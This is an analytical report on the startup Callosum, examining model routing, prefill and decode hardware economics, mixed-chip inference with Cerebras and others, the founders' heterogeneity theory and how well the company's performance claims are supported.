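Some of the failures came from how agents passed work to each other. In one programming task, the agents that analysed and tested the problem raised so many unlikely cases that the agent writing the code failed. In a mathematics problem, one agent found the right answer, a second left it out of a summary, and the first then switched to a wrong one. A pipeline that passes a supplier number from one field to another avoids the second kind of failure, because no agent has to summarise the number.

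In about 80% of cases, the team and the single agent either both succeeded or both failed. Gao and colleagues concluded that the hardest subtask limits the whole system, regardless of which agents do the rest. They recommend improving the agent that handles that subtask before upgrading the others. This supports the main idea of Callosum's design, to spend more on the difficult blocks and less on the easy ones.

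They also tested routing and cascades, but between a single agent and a team, whereas Callosum routes between cheap and expensive models. Accuracy rose by 1.1% to 12%. The paper gives two figures for the largest cost saving, 20% in its summary and 88.1% in its introduction, and a buyer should not count on either. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a system that chose a different team for each query performed about as well as its rivals at 6% to 45% of their cost. Both experiments suggest that routing can save money without loss of accuracy, but how much depends on how wasteful the alternative was. A customer who now sends every step to a frontier model could save much more than one who already uses a small model for the easy steps.

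## Why would different parts of the work suit different chips?

Once Callosum's software has chosen a model for a block, it places that model on the chip that can run it most efficiently, SiliconANGLE reports. The choice of chip matters because a language model's two kinds of work, reading a prompt (prefill) and writing an answer (decode), strain different parts of a chip.

### Prefill and decode

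Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, runs on Nvidia's B200 GPU. The model takes up 70 GB. The GPU has 192 GB of memory and can read 8,000 GB from it per second, according to *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (Asgar, Nguyen and Katti, 2025).

In prefill, the software turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and the chip passes these lists through the model's layers. A model this size might have 80 layers. In each one, the chip multiplies the lists by that layer's parameters. It also combines each token's list with information from the tokens before it, a step called attention. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process all its tokens together. It fetches some parameters from memory and uses them for every token in the prompt before fetching more. Prefill ends when the chip produces the first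 token of the answer.

In decode, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip can't process several at once. It has to fetch all 70 GB again for each token.

Each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so one token needs about 140 billion operations. Finn's *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* puts the B200's peak speed at 4.5 quadrillion operations per second. Reading the model once takes 70 ÷ 8,000 = 0.00875 seconds, and in that time the chip could do the arithmetic for about 280 tokens. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs at least 0.31 seconds of arithmetic, far longer than the read. A decode step needs only 0.00003 seconds of arithmetic, so the chip spends more than 99% of the step waiting for memory.

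Engineers therefore call prefill compute-bound and decode memory-bound. The memory bottleneck has grown worse. Between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at one standard kind of arithmetic, while their memory bandwidth (the rate at which they can read data) grew only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

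Published results fit this account. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, left about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle while processing 4,000-token prompts. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) studied decode with a computer model calibrated on published measurements. In the model, doubling memory bandwidth cut the time per output token by 39% to 49%, while doubling arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

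### A speed limit for one user

Since the chip has to read the model again for every token, memory sets an upper limit on how fast one user can receive an answer:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

For the 70 GB model on a B200, the limit is 8,000 ÷ 70, or about 114 tokens per second, and faster arithmetic would not raise it.

Real chips fall short of the limit. In *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) ran Llama2-7B, a small model of about 13.5 GB, on an A100 that reads 1,600 GB per second. The formula allows 119 tokens per second, but they measured between 73 and 84.

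Engineers can raise the limit in several ways. They can spread the model over eight GPUs that read their shares at the same time, which would allow over 900 tokens per second if the GPUs lost no time exchanging results. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.2, for instance, activates about 40 billion per token, according to Finn. At one byte each, a single B200's bandwidth would limit it to 200 tokens per second. A small model can also predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

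### The KV cache and sharing a chip

As well as the parameters, the chip reads the KV cache, which holds two lists of numbers that attention needs for every earlier token in every layer. One list, the key, helps determine how relevant that token is to the new one, and the other, the value, holds the information to pass on. Recomputing these lists at every step would waste a great deal of arithmetic, so the chip stores them during prefill and adds to the cache with each new token.

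Its size depends on the model's design. Suppose the model has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) in each, with 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. One token then takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A 10,000-token prompt takes about 3.3 GB. Other designs differ widely. GLM-5.2 needs only 95 KB per token, while the much smaller but older Llama2-7B needs more than 500 KB.

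The chip has to read all the parameters and the entire cache for each output token, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. With 10,000 tokens in the cache, the maximum speed for one user drops from 114 tokens per second to 109.

An operator who gave each customer a whole GPU at that speed would have to charge a lot, so each GPU serves many customers in a batch. At each step, the GPU reads the parameters once to produce one token for every customer, but it still has to read each customer's cache. The limits below assume each customer has 10,000 tokens in the cache.

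| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 GB | 109 | 109 |
| 10 | 103 GB | 78 | 778 |
| 30 | 168 GB | 48 | 1,426 |

With 30 users, the GPU produces 13 times as many tokens as with one, so each token costs about a thirteenth as much, but each user waits more than twice as long. The GPU could hold 37 such users before running out of memory. Longer prompts would lower that number and increase the amount of data the GPU reads at each step.

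### Cerebras's trade

A GPU keeps a model's parameters in stacks of memory beside the processor. Callosum is adding Cerebras's wafer-sized processors to its service, and these have a faster kind of memory, SRAM, built into the processor itself. Cerebras's CS-3 system can read 21 petabytes (21 million GB) per second, according to Techzine, or about 2,600 times as much as a B200 GPU.

The drawback is that one wafer holds only 44 GB (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*), less than a quarter of a B200's memory. A GPU keeps most of its data in stacks outside the processor, so Talpade's claim that a wafer has 350 times the SRAM of a typical GPU leaves out most of the GPU's memory. The 70 GB model would fit on one B200 but need two wafers. A customer would need about 20 Cerebras systems to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with very long prompts, or about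 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Xie and colleagues put the initial cost at more than $20 million.

Higher bandwidth also increases speed less than the formula suggests. For the 70 GB model, the formula gives 300,000 tokens per second on a CS-3, but Xie and colleagues expect about 2,000 per user on frontier models. At these speeds, other delays matter more, such as passing data between wafers. Usami and colleagues saw the same effect on 72 chips from Groq, which also makes SRAM-based processors. The chips' combined bandwidth would have allowed more than 400,000 tokens per second, but they produced about 330.

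Even so, 2,000 tokens per second is about 20 times the 100 that Xie and colleagues consider realistic for current Nvidia GPUs with a reasonable number of users. Agents benefit most from the extra speed. The invoice agent's 20,000 output tokens, written one call after another, would take 200 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 10 seconds at 2,000. A company that processes its invoices overnight has no reason to pay for faster output, but someone watching an agent work might.

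Ma and Patterson think SRAM alone is not enough, because language models soon outgrew it and both Cerebras and Groq had to add outside memory. The two work at Google, which makes competing chips, but the figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro support their point about capacity.

### Moving the cache between machines

When separate machines handle prefill and decode, an arrangement called disaggregated inference, the first has to send the KV cache to the second over a network. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB per second, and the cache for a 10,000-token prompt takes

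3.3 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.07 seconds.

If the decode machine is a GPU, this delay hardly matters, because writing a 500-token answer at 109 tokens per second takes 4.6 seconds. A Cerebras system could write the same answer in 0.25 seconds, and the transfer would add more than 25% to that time. Engineers can hide much of the delay by sending each layer's part of the cache while the prefill machine works on the next layer.

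Usami and colleagues derived a rule for when the transfer is worthwhile. The time spent moving the cache has to be less than the time saved in decode:

input tokens × transfer time per token < output tokens × time saved per token.

They applied it to prefill on an A100 and decode on Groq chips, joined by an ordinary 25-gigabit link. Splitting the work was worthwhile unless the prompt was more than about 42 to 52 times as long as the answer. Each call in the invoice example has ten input tokens for every output token, well below that limit, but a request to read a long contract and answer yes or no would exceed it.

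Distance makes the problem much worse. In *PDD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prefill and decode in separate data centres, where the transfer took between 1 and 20 seconds. The delay affected agents most because they send long prompts and often receive short answers. But agents also resend much of the same text. In the traffic they examined, the system had already processed about 90% of the average prompt. A decode machine that keeps the old cache needs only the new part, which cuts the data transferred by up to a factor of ten.

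### Results from mixed systems

Asgar and colleagues tried to find the cheapest combination of chips for running an AI agent. Two of the three authors work at Gimlet Labs, a startup that also builds software for mixed hardware. The third works at Intel, whose Gaudi 3 chip does well in the results. Their method resembles the assignment of blocks to models, but it uses chips instead of models and adds the cost of moving data.

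They applied it to a voice assistant that searches the web. Ordinary processors were cheap enough for the speech and search tasks, so they focused on the language model. The study covered four versions of Llama 3 and six chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. In one test, the first token had to arrive within 250 milliseconds and each later one within 20. In the other, speed didn't matter and the goal was to get the most tokens per dollar.

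The best combination was a B200 for prefill and a Gaudi 3 for decode, which beat using B200s for both. An H100, from the GPU generation before the B200, roughly matched an all-B200 system when a Gaudi 3 did the decoding. A company with H100s might therefore add cheaper chips instead of replacing them.

These results come from a performance model fitted to measurements of individual chips. Asgar and colleagues did not report tests of a running mixed cluster, and their costs leave out data-centre fees and engineering. Some of the saving also comes from the low price of Intel's Gaudi 3, not from matching each phase to a suitable chip. At $12,500, a Gaudi 3 costs $3.38 for each GB per second of memory bandwidth, against $5.00 for a $40,000 B200, and less than half as much as the B200 per unit of 16-bit arithmetic. The saving would shrink if Nvidia cut its prices.

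Wei and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, provide stronger evidence because they built such a system. Four Tenstorrent chips, which use cheaper memory and cost about $1,300 each, handled prefill, and one A100 handled decode. They compared it with a system that used one A100 for each phase, measuring how many requests per second each could serve while meeting its time limits at least 90% of the time. With a model of 14 billion parameters, the mixed system served 3.2 times as many requests, or 4.8 times as many per dollar of hardware. With the smallest model, of 4 billion parameters, it served 24 requests per second, compared with 45.6 for the two A100s, because one A100 could process the short prompts faster than the four cheap chips.

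Two details limit what an agent company can infer from this. With the largest model, splitting the phases did only about 10% better than using the same mixed hardware to run each whole request on one kind of chip or the other. Wei and colleagues also switched off the reuse of already processed text. Agents rely on that reuse, and it removes much of the prefill work where the cheap chips saved money.

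In Wang and colleagues' tests of chips from five unnamed vendors, one chip ran prefill at 81% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and decode at 210%, which makes it an obvious candidate for decode alone. The other four were slower than the H100 at both, and one ran decode at only 3.5% of the H100's speed. An operator would have reason to use those four only if they were cheap enough or if it couldn't get Nvidia's chips.

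In Cerebras's commercial service, AMD GPUs now process the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and CS-3 systems write the answers. Talpade reports that the switch on 14 November 2026 from CS-3s doing both jobs raised throughput per megawatt to five times its previous level, with no loss of speed for users. If the CS-3s' time was what limited throughput, at least four-fifths of it had been going to prompts, where their design offers little advantage.

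In July, Cerebras was already advertising a fivefold gain over "existing solutions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026). eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* noted that nobody had yet published end-to-end tests. The November figure supports a narrower claim, because it compares Cerebras with Cerebras for a few hours on one model. Talpade gives no cost and no comparison with a GPU-only service, which might well produce more tokens per megawatt at a lower speed. Other companies do see value in the arrangement, including Nvidia, which agreed on 1 December to pair its GPUs with Cerebras systems, according to Peddie's *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (2026).

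### What mixing chips costs

Each kind of chip needs its own kernels, the low-level programs that carry out steps such as attention. A kernel for an Nvidia GPU won't run on a Tenstorrent chip, and a poorly written one can waste the hardware's capacity. Wei and colleagues had to convert the KV cache from Tenstorrent's format to the A100's. A simple program took 72 milliseconds per request, while the kernel they wrote for this took 1.5 milliseconds. They also had to modify Tenstorrent's software to learn when each layer was ready to send. Callosum offers to do this kind of work for its customers. It could do the work once for each chip and spread the cost over all its customers, but it would have to repeat much of it as chips and models change.

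Chips also represent numbers differently. *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common programs for moving a KV cache copy bytes without checking their format. If the two machines expect different formats, the transfer succeeds but the second machine misreads the data, with no error message. Even when the formats agree, two chips may round differently or add numbers in a different order, and the model will occasionally choose a different token. In an agent's task, that token could change every later step.

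It is hard to tell how much such differences reduce accuracy. Wei and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for prefill and 16-bit numbers for decode, and scores on mathematics tests stayed close to those of a fully 16-bit system. They concluded that using 8-bit numbers throughout lowers accuracy on harder problems. Their larger model did lose 2 points on each of two competition tests, but the smaller one gained 1 point on one and 7.5 on the other, so chance may explain much of the variation.

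Faults also become harder to find. If an invoice comes back with the wrong total, the cause may be the model, either chip, the conversion between formats or the network. At the software conference QCon SF in November, a Cerebras engineering executive said the main difficulties included how to debug requests that "hop between accelerators" and how to handle a failure partway through an answer. If a decode machine fails, for example, the software has to find another copy of the cache or process the prompt again.

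Machines may also stand idle when demand changes. Suppose an operator has ten prefill machines and ten decode machines, all fully busy. Its customers then begin to reuse more text, and the prefill work per request falls by half. Five prefill machines now sit idle, but the operator can't serve more requests because the decode machines are still fully busy. With twenty identical GPUs, it could move some from prefill to decode and serve a third more requests. Xie and colleagues point out that a buyer of specialised machines fixes this ratio when ordering, although the machines should last five years or more. Agents have already upset such plans, because their reuse of text reduced the work of prefill but not of decode.

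Large operators can cope with these shifts more easily. Finn, a founder of Doubleword, argues that companies should always separate the phases once they have enough traffic, a fast enough network and a way to keep the two groups of machines in balance. But Modular, which makes software for running AI models, saw splitting reduce performance by 20% to 30% in tests where the workload was too small or the GPUs were badly tuned for it. A startup with few customers is more at risk of this than Cerebras, unless it can rent chips by the hour and change the mix as orders arrive.

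Software can recover part of the loss. In Hadidi's simulations, operators who chose their hardware early and then kept every setting fixed lost a median of 36% of their useful output as models and conditions changed. Adjusting how many of the same chips served each phase, and how the model was divided among them, reduced the loss to 9%.

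## Why do the founders think mixed systems beat uniform ones?

According to AI World, the company is named after the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Chief executive Danyal Akarca and chief technology officer Jascha Achterberg both have doctorates in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematics and simulation to study how brains process information. Akarca told Kahn that the large AI labs are betting that "one model will rule them all", and that his company's work proves them wrong. That work consists of a 2023 experiment on an artificial network and a much broader theory from 2026.

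### A network with costly wiring

In November 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of how a neural network develops when long connections are harder to form. According to Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023), an announcement from Achterberg's scholarship programme, the researchers gave each node, the artificial counterpart of a neuron, a fixed position in a virtual space. The further apart two nodes were, the harder it was to connect them during training.

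*Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024), a follow-up, sets out the quantity that training minimises in such a network:

task error + γ × sum over all connections of (strength × distance × communicability).

Communicability measures how easily signals pass between two nodes by all available routes, and γ sets how much the wiring matters compared with the task. When γ is zero, no connection is penalised.

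The task was a simplified maze of the kind that researchers give to rats and macaques. The network had to keep track of the start, the goal and the steps between them, and choose the shortest route. As it learned, it developed hubs, a few highly connected nodes that carried much of the traffic. According to *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), it also became sparse (it had few connections), modular (its nodes formed clusters) and "small-world" (a signal could still get from any node to any other in a few steps). Brains share all these features.

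*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* suggests that the resemblance is more than superficial. Only networks with a spatial layout predicted activity in human brain scans, and the prediction depended on placing the brain regions in their true positions.

The 2023 study is good evidence that a limit on resources can produce an elaborate structure without anyone designing it, but much weaker evidence for mixing chips. The network had only one kind of node, and the researchers didn't compare it with a network of several kinds. Individual nodes became less specialised in one respect, because each responded to a mixture of the maze's properties instead of representing a single location. Achterberg limited the lesson at the time, telling Gates Cambridge that a system built for human-like problems would end up resembling a brain, and contrasting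 it with systems on large computing clusters, which do very different work.

### The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity

In *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026) make the general argument that the company relies on. All three work at Callosum, and they first shared the manuscript on 26 February 2026, the day the company announced its first funding. They propose one model for ecosystems, brains, economies and computers, in which an "agent" can be a species, a neuron, a worker or a chip.

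The model arranges all possible skills around a circle. Each agent has a speciality, μ, and a breadth, σ, and its ability falls on both sides of the speciality in a bell curve. The area under every agent's curve is 1, so an agent can be very good at a few things or mediocre at many.

A network, Q, links the agents, and their joint output is

W = 1ᵀ(I + Q)w.

Here w lists the agents' individual output curves, I counts each agent's own output once, Q adds the output of the agents linked to it, and 1ᵀ sums the results. For two agents joined by a link of strength 1, this gives W = 2(w₁ + w₂).

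Demand is another curve on the same circle. A program repeatedly adjusts each agent's speciality and breadth to reduce the shortfall, measured as (demand − output) ÷ output wherever output is below demand. Surplus output carries no penalty. The model represents scarcity by dividing all output by a fixed number, which is larger when resources are scarcer.

Suppose demand has two equal peaks on opposite sides of the circle, each shaped like the curve of one specialist with σ = 0.5. Suppose also that scarcity halves all output, which cancels the doubling from the link. The agents then meet the following share of demand.

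| Agents | Demand met |
|---|---|
| Two specialists, one at each peak | 100% |
| Two identical generalists, spread evenly round the circle | 61% |
| Two identical specialists, both at the same peak | 50% |

The generalists waste much of their output on unwanted skills between the peaks. Artis and colleagues found the same pattern with two countries that faced a two-peaked demand for goods. Without trade, both became generalists with nearly identical output, but with trade, each specialised in one peak and together they met more of the demand.

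They draw three claims from many such simulations. A system becomes more heterogeneous as it optimises its performance, the variety in demand limits how heterogeneous it can become, and the communication network determines how far the differences spread.

The researchers measure heterogeneity with an index that runs from 0 for identical agents to N − 1 for N completely different ones. The two specialists above score 0.98 out of a possible 1. When the researchers added agents to systems facing eight demand curves, the index rose and then levelled off. Its final level correlated closely with the variety in the demand (r = 0.90), though a correlation across eight hand-made curves is only suggestive.

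To test the role of the network, they divided eight agents into groups that could not communicate with one another. The index was 0.18 when every agent worked alone, 0.97 in pairs, about 1.2 in fours and 1.46 when all eight worked together. The shortfall also fell by nearly four orders of magnitude, but some of that improvement comes from the formula for W itself. It counts an agent's output once if the agent works alone and eight times if it is fully linked to seven others, whether or not their skills differ.

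Artis and colleagues add that the principle applies recursively, so varied tasks call for varied algorithms, which in turn call for varied chips. This would justify Callosum's mixing of both models and hardware.

In his conference talk, Bertagnoli said the company had "proved it mathematically", according to the transcript from AI Engineer. The paper's proofs establish only that the heterogeneity index and the optimisation are well defined. The principle rests on simulations and verbal arguments. The simulations reproduce known findings from several fields, but this is less impressive than it sounds because some are almost the same simulation with new labels. For both ecology and finance, the researchers put two identical agents at one point on a circle and two different agents on opposite sides, then moved a peak of demand around it. The different pair was bound to do better on average,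 because the peak is never more than a quarter of a turn from one of them but can be half a turn from both identical agents.

### When uniform systems win

The best system consists of generalists if demand is the same for every skill, and of identical specialists if demand is concentrated in one narrow range of skills. Agents also have no need to differ when resources are abundant, because even badly matched agents then produce enough of everything.

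Communication costs can also reverse the result. In one experiment, six agents formed two closely linked groups with a weak link between them. As the researchers raised the cost of communication between dissimilar agents, the members of each group suddenly became nearly identical, though the two groups still differed from each other. At the highest costs, all six agents were the same.

A uniform system can also beat a mixed one when demand changes but stays close to what the uniform system does best. Artis and colleagues started demand at the shared speciality of two identical agents and let it drift at random. The identical pair produced four times as much on average as a mixed pair, though the mixed pair's output was steadier. They compare heterogeneity to an insurance policy, with a "modest" loss of peak performance, but the mixed pair's average output was three-quarters lower here, which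 a company would not consider modest.

The founders consider completely uniform demand unrealistic for any large system, because it would mean repeating one indivisible operation at a fixed rate, as a quartz clock does. AI is a harder case for their argument than most, since so much of the work is matrix multiplication. They answer that the same operation can need different amounts of memory and different speeds, as in prefill and decode, and that these differences count as variety.

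Prefill and decode would need different hardware even if every customer used the same model, so the case for mixed chips doesn't depend on the case for mixed models. Mixed models don't necessarily need mixed chips either, because two very different language models may make almost identical demands on a GPU. Artis and colleagues acknowledge that the recursive argument fails if the differences between agents disappear from one layer to the next, but they don't measure whether this happens in a data centre.

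Of the limitations they list, the most important for AI is that the paper's model can't represent agents with different overall ability. A frontier model may beat a small one at reading contracts, writing code and planning, but the fixed area under each curve rules this out. A frontier model also costs more to run, so one could treat it as several agents, but the paper doesn't do this. The paper's model also ignores the order in which steps must happen, though they argue in an appendix that the principle would still hold. It leaves out resource depletion and doesn't readily explain traits that all members of a system share, such as the long necks of giraffes.

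### From the circle to the data centre

A data-centre operator would want to know what a mixed system costs to run. The model can include a penalty for communication between dissimilar agents, but Artis and colleagues use it in only two experiments, neither about data centres. They also assume that each task goes to the agent best suited to it. They argue that a mixed system would still be the safer choice if tasks were assigned at random, just as a diversified portfolio is safer for an investor who can't predict returns. This argument doesn't account for the cost of the software that assigns the tasks, or of that software's mistakes.

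The simulation leaves out the work of porting software to a new kind of chip. Adopting a real one can take months of engineering, as Norrsken VC notes. The simulation also leaves out the savings from making or buying many identical parts. One experiment gives larger systems better access to resources, but the benefit is the same for mixed and uniform systems.

The two-peaked example shows how much these omissions could matter. About five generalists would meet all the demand that two specialists meet. Suppose every chip costs c, preparing the software for each kind of chip costs F, and the operator needs k times the output in the example. The mixed system is cheaper if

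2F + 2kc < F + 5kc, or F < 3kc.

If either kind of chip costs $30,000 and porting the software costs $3 million, the mixed system starts to save money at about 67 specialised chips, which replace about 167 general ones. Porting is therefore a serious obstacle for a small buyer but a minor one for a large operator. Mass production is harder to overcome because it lowers the price of general chips. If a general chip costs less than two-fifths as much as a specialised one, the uniform system is cheaper at any size.

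All the paper's results about computing come from simulation. In one experiment, six agents stood for processors, and a strong penalty pulled each towards the task that its hardware did best. The system scored 0.69 out of 1 with identical hardware and 0.94 with mixed hardware that matched the workload perfectly. When the researchers moved each chip's speciality by 0.2, about 3% of the way round the circle, the score dropped to 0.81. That small mismatch removed more than half the advantage of mixing, which is a concern for anyone buying specialised chips for a workload that may change.

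A second experiment compared systems of 2 to 25 agents facing demand with two peaks. The mixed system performed close to its best with four agents, while the uniform one needed about eleven to match it. Beyond that, the two performed equally well. Artis and colleagues say the units are arbitrary, so the result doesn't show that mixing saves seven chips in eleven. The set-up also favoured the mixed system, because its hardware matched the two peaks while the uniform hardware was set halfway between them, where demand was lowest. A chipmaker with only one product would not design it for the work customers want least, and GPUs are very good at the most common operation in AI.

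Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD, which combines several kinds of accelerator, is the closest the paper comes to evidence from real hardware. Nvidia announced it 18 days after the manuscript appeared, and Artis and colleagues take it as validation of their prediction. The announcement shows that the largest maker of GPUs sees a use for mixed hardware, but not that the mixture outperforms a uniform system of the same price. Chips also take years to develop, so Nvidia must have planned the system long before the paper appeared. The mixed systems that Wei and colleagues and Cerebras have run are better evidence, though they tested particular pairs of chips and not a general law. Callosum has also reported results on real chips, but these compare its service with other products and don't test the theory.

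### One general model on standard chips

Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument on the other side in *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human insight. Chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but a computer using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. In each case, building in human knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while computation kept getting cheaper.

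Sutton's warning applies to Callosum. He names space and multiple agents among the ideas that researchers should not build into their systems. The founders built space into their 2023 network, and their company builds systems of many agents. If he is right, a general model may learn to divide up its own work better than outside software can. Claude Fable 5.2, with its subordinate agents, is an early example of a model that divides up its own work.

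Sutton's lesson applies less to chips. He notes that the winning chess program ran on special hardware, so his objection is to hand-built knowledge, not specialised machines. Stratechery makes the practical case for standard chips. GPUs offer fast arithmetic for prefill, plenty of memory for decode, and links that let several chips pool their memory, so hardware bought for training also works for inference. Anthropic, for example, agreed to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The founders' theory also leaves out the benefit of being able to move general chips easily from one job to another.

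Artis and colleagues reply that their principle is compatible with the bitter lesson. They want to extend learning and search from a model's parameters to the joint design of algorithms and hardware, so that a program would find the right mixture instead of a person. This is already practical for routing, and Callosum's move from hand-made assignments to a predictor is much what Sutton would have advised. It is further off for hardware, because a program can test thousands of routing choices in a day but a new chip takes years to make.

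The two sides disagree mainly about whether computing will remain scarce. Artis and colleagues accept that a uniform system would do as well as a mixed one if resources were unlimited. They also accept that scaling uniform systems might lead to general intelligence, though perhaps not at an affordable price. Sutton expects computation to keep getting cheaper, which would shrink the advantage of mixed systems on any fixed task. If customers respond by asking for longer and harder tasks, computing will remain scarce and the advantage could last.

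Progress in models also weakens the case for mixed systems. Achterberg conceded to Kahn that single models are "perfectly fine" for simple problems, and each new generation makes more problems simple enough for a single model to handle.

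## How good is the evidence that Callosum makes AI cheaper and faster?

Every published figure for Callosum's performance comes from the company. Investors and journalists have repeated them, in Norrsken VC's case almost word for word, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of Tailored Inference. Even Cerebras (2026), whose partnership with Callosum produced the main August results, gave no performance figures when it announced the deal.

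| Date | Task | Baseline | Callosum's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Complex work such as computer use | "Identical hardware" | Twice the accuracy, seven times the speed, a quarter of the cost | Kahn |
| 2026 talk | Questions about long documents | GPT-5.2 | 5 times faster and 7 times cheaper on Cerebras chips; 3 times faster and 12 times cheaper on SambaNova's | AI Engineer |
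| 2026 talk | Web browsing from images | GPT-5.2 alone | 3 times faster, 3.7 times cheaper | AI Engineer |
| August 2026 | Agents in financial services | An unnamed frontier model on GPUs | 4 times faster, 70% lower compute cost, 10% better task success | AlbionVC |
| August 2026 | "Some inference tasks" | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.7 times faster, with better output | SiliconANGLE |
| August 2026 | Not stated | GPT-5 | Same accuracy, 5 times the speed, a fifth of the cost | DCVC |
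| Undated | Round Treasury's invoices and receipts | Not stated | Mean time per document cut from 15.9 to 2.1 seconds | AI Engineer |

Callosum advertises "orders-of-magnitude improvements in capabilities and cost" on its home page. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten. In the table, only the twelvefold saving on SambaNova's chips is that large, though Callosum has also reported gains of more than tenfold for another pair of web-browsing models and for the image work within browsing.

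### Missing details

The February claim is the vaguest. Callosum didn't disclose which model it compared itself with, the number of tasks or the prices. "Identical hardware" probably means a cluster of identical chips, since Dina describes the baseline as a conventional GPU setup. If accuracy doubled, the baseline got at most half the tasks right, so few companies would have trusted it to make payments.

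In August, Callosum specified the industry and the type of hardware but not the frontier model or its settings. The settings alone could change the result substantially. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in that family, has a Fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If Callosum's baseline was a model like this in its standard mode, switching to the fast one could cut Callosum's speed lead from 4 times to 1.6 times, while the doubled price would raise its cost saving from 70% to 85%.

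The "10%" is also ambiguous. If the frontier model completed half its tasks, a relative gain of 10% would raise the success rate to 55%, while a gain of ten percentage points would raise it to 60%. Callosum reported its web-browsing gains in relative terms, so the August figure may well be relative too.

Callosum also did not say how many tasks it ran. Suppose the frontier model completed 80 out of 100 and Callosum's system completed 88, a relative gain of 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +18 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks each, the interval would be roughly 5 to 11 points. Running both systems on the same tasks would narrow the interval further.

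Callosum compared its system with Luna, the cheapest and fastest model in the GPT-5.6 family, but published neither the tasks nor a measure of "better output". The claim covers only "some" tasks, which suggests that Callosum picked the ones where it did well, though any company would do that in a launch announcement. SiliconANGLE reports that Callosum promises lower infrastructure costs, but does not report how its price compares with Luna's.

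The Round Treasury result, a speed-up of about 7.6 times, is more useful because it concerns a named customer and a specific job. But it omits the number of documents, the previous model, the price and the error rate, and a faster system that makes more mistakes could cost the customer money. The mean can also mislead. If 90 of 100 documents took 5 seconds and ten difficult ones took 114, the mean would be 15.9 seconds. Cutting every document to 2.1 seconds would then make the typical one only 2.4 times faster, and most of the improvement in the mean would come from the ten slow ones. The median and a figure for the slowest documents would show how much the typical document improved.

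LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests between models, reported its own test more carefully. It compared two programs that classify requests for a router and found that one was 5.43 times as fast as the other at the median but 3.88 times as fast at the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish. LiteLLM also warned that the test didn't establish the quality of the final answers, savings on customers' bills or performance under heavy load. Callosum could publish the same kind of information without revealing how its software works.

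### The cost of a successful task

Customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a fairer measure than the cost of a task is

cost per success = cost per task ÷ success rate.

If the cost falls by 70% and the success rate rises by 10% in relative terms, the cost per success becomes

0.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.27

of its old value, a drop of about 73%. If the 10% means percentage points, the answer depends on where the baseline started. Going from 80% to 90% gives a drop of 73% again, while going from 20% to 30% gives 80%. The ambiguity therefore hardly affects this measure unless the frontier model was failing most of the time. The February figures imply a larger drop, of 87.5%, because a quarter of the cost buys twice as many successes.

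This calculation counts only computing, and failures often cost much more than that. If the frontier model costs $1 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, and each failure takes $5 of an employee's time to fix, the full cost per task is

$1.00 + 0.20 × $5 = $2.00.

With Callosum's August figures, the total cost would be $0.30 + 0.12 × $5 = $0.90, or 55% less. The customer saves 70 cents on computing and 40 cents on corrections. If the computing had cost only 10 cents to begin with, most of the saving would come from needing fewer corrections.

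How cheap a model looks also depends on what counts as a success. In Fronset's September benchmark, *Best Models for Structured Data & Fact Extraction* (2026), the model MiniMax M3 produced structured output that needed repair on 25.1% of attempts. A company that counted those attempts as successes would make MiniMax M3 look cheaper than it was. Callosum hasn't said whether a person, a program or another model judged its financial tasks.

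"Compute cost" may also differ from what customers pay. Callosum has to charge for its software, and if it keeps part of the saving, a customer's bill will fall by less than 70%.

### The speed of the whole task

A faster model speeds up only the part of a task that the model performs. An agent also waits for websites to load, databases to respond and sometimes people to approve a payment. If model calls take 80% of the time and become seven times faster, the task takes

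0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.31

of its original time, so the whole task is about 3.2 times faster. Even if the model calls took no time at all, the task could be only five times faster. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

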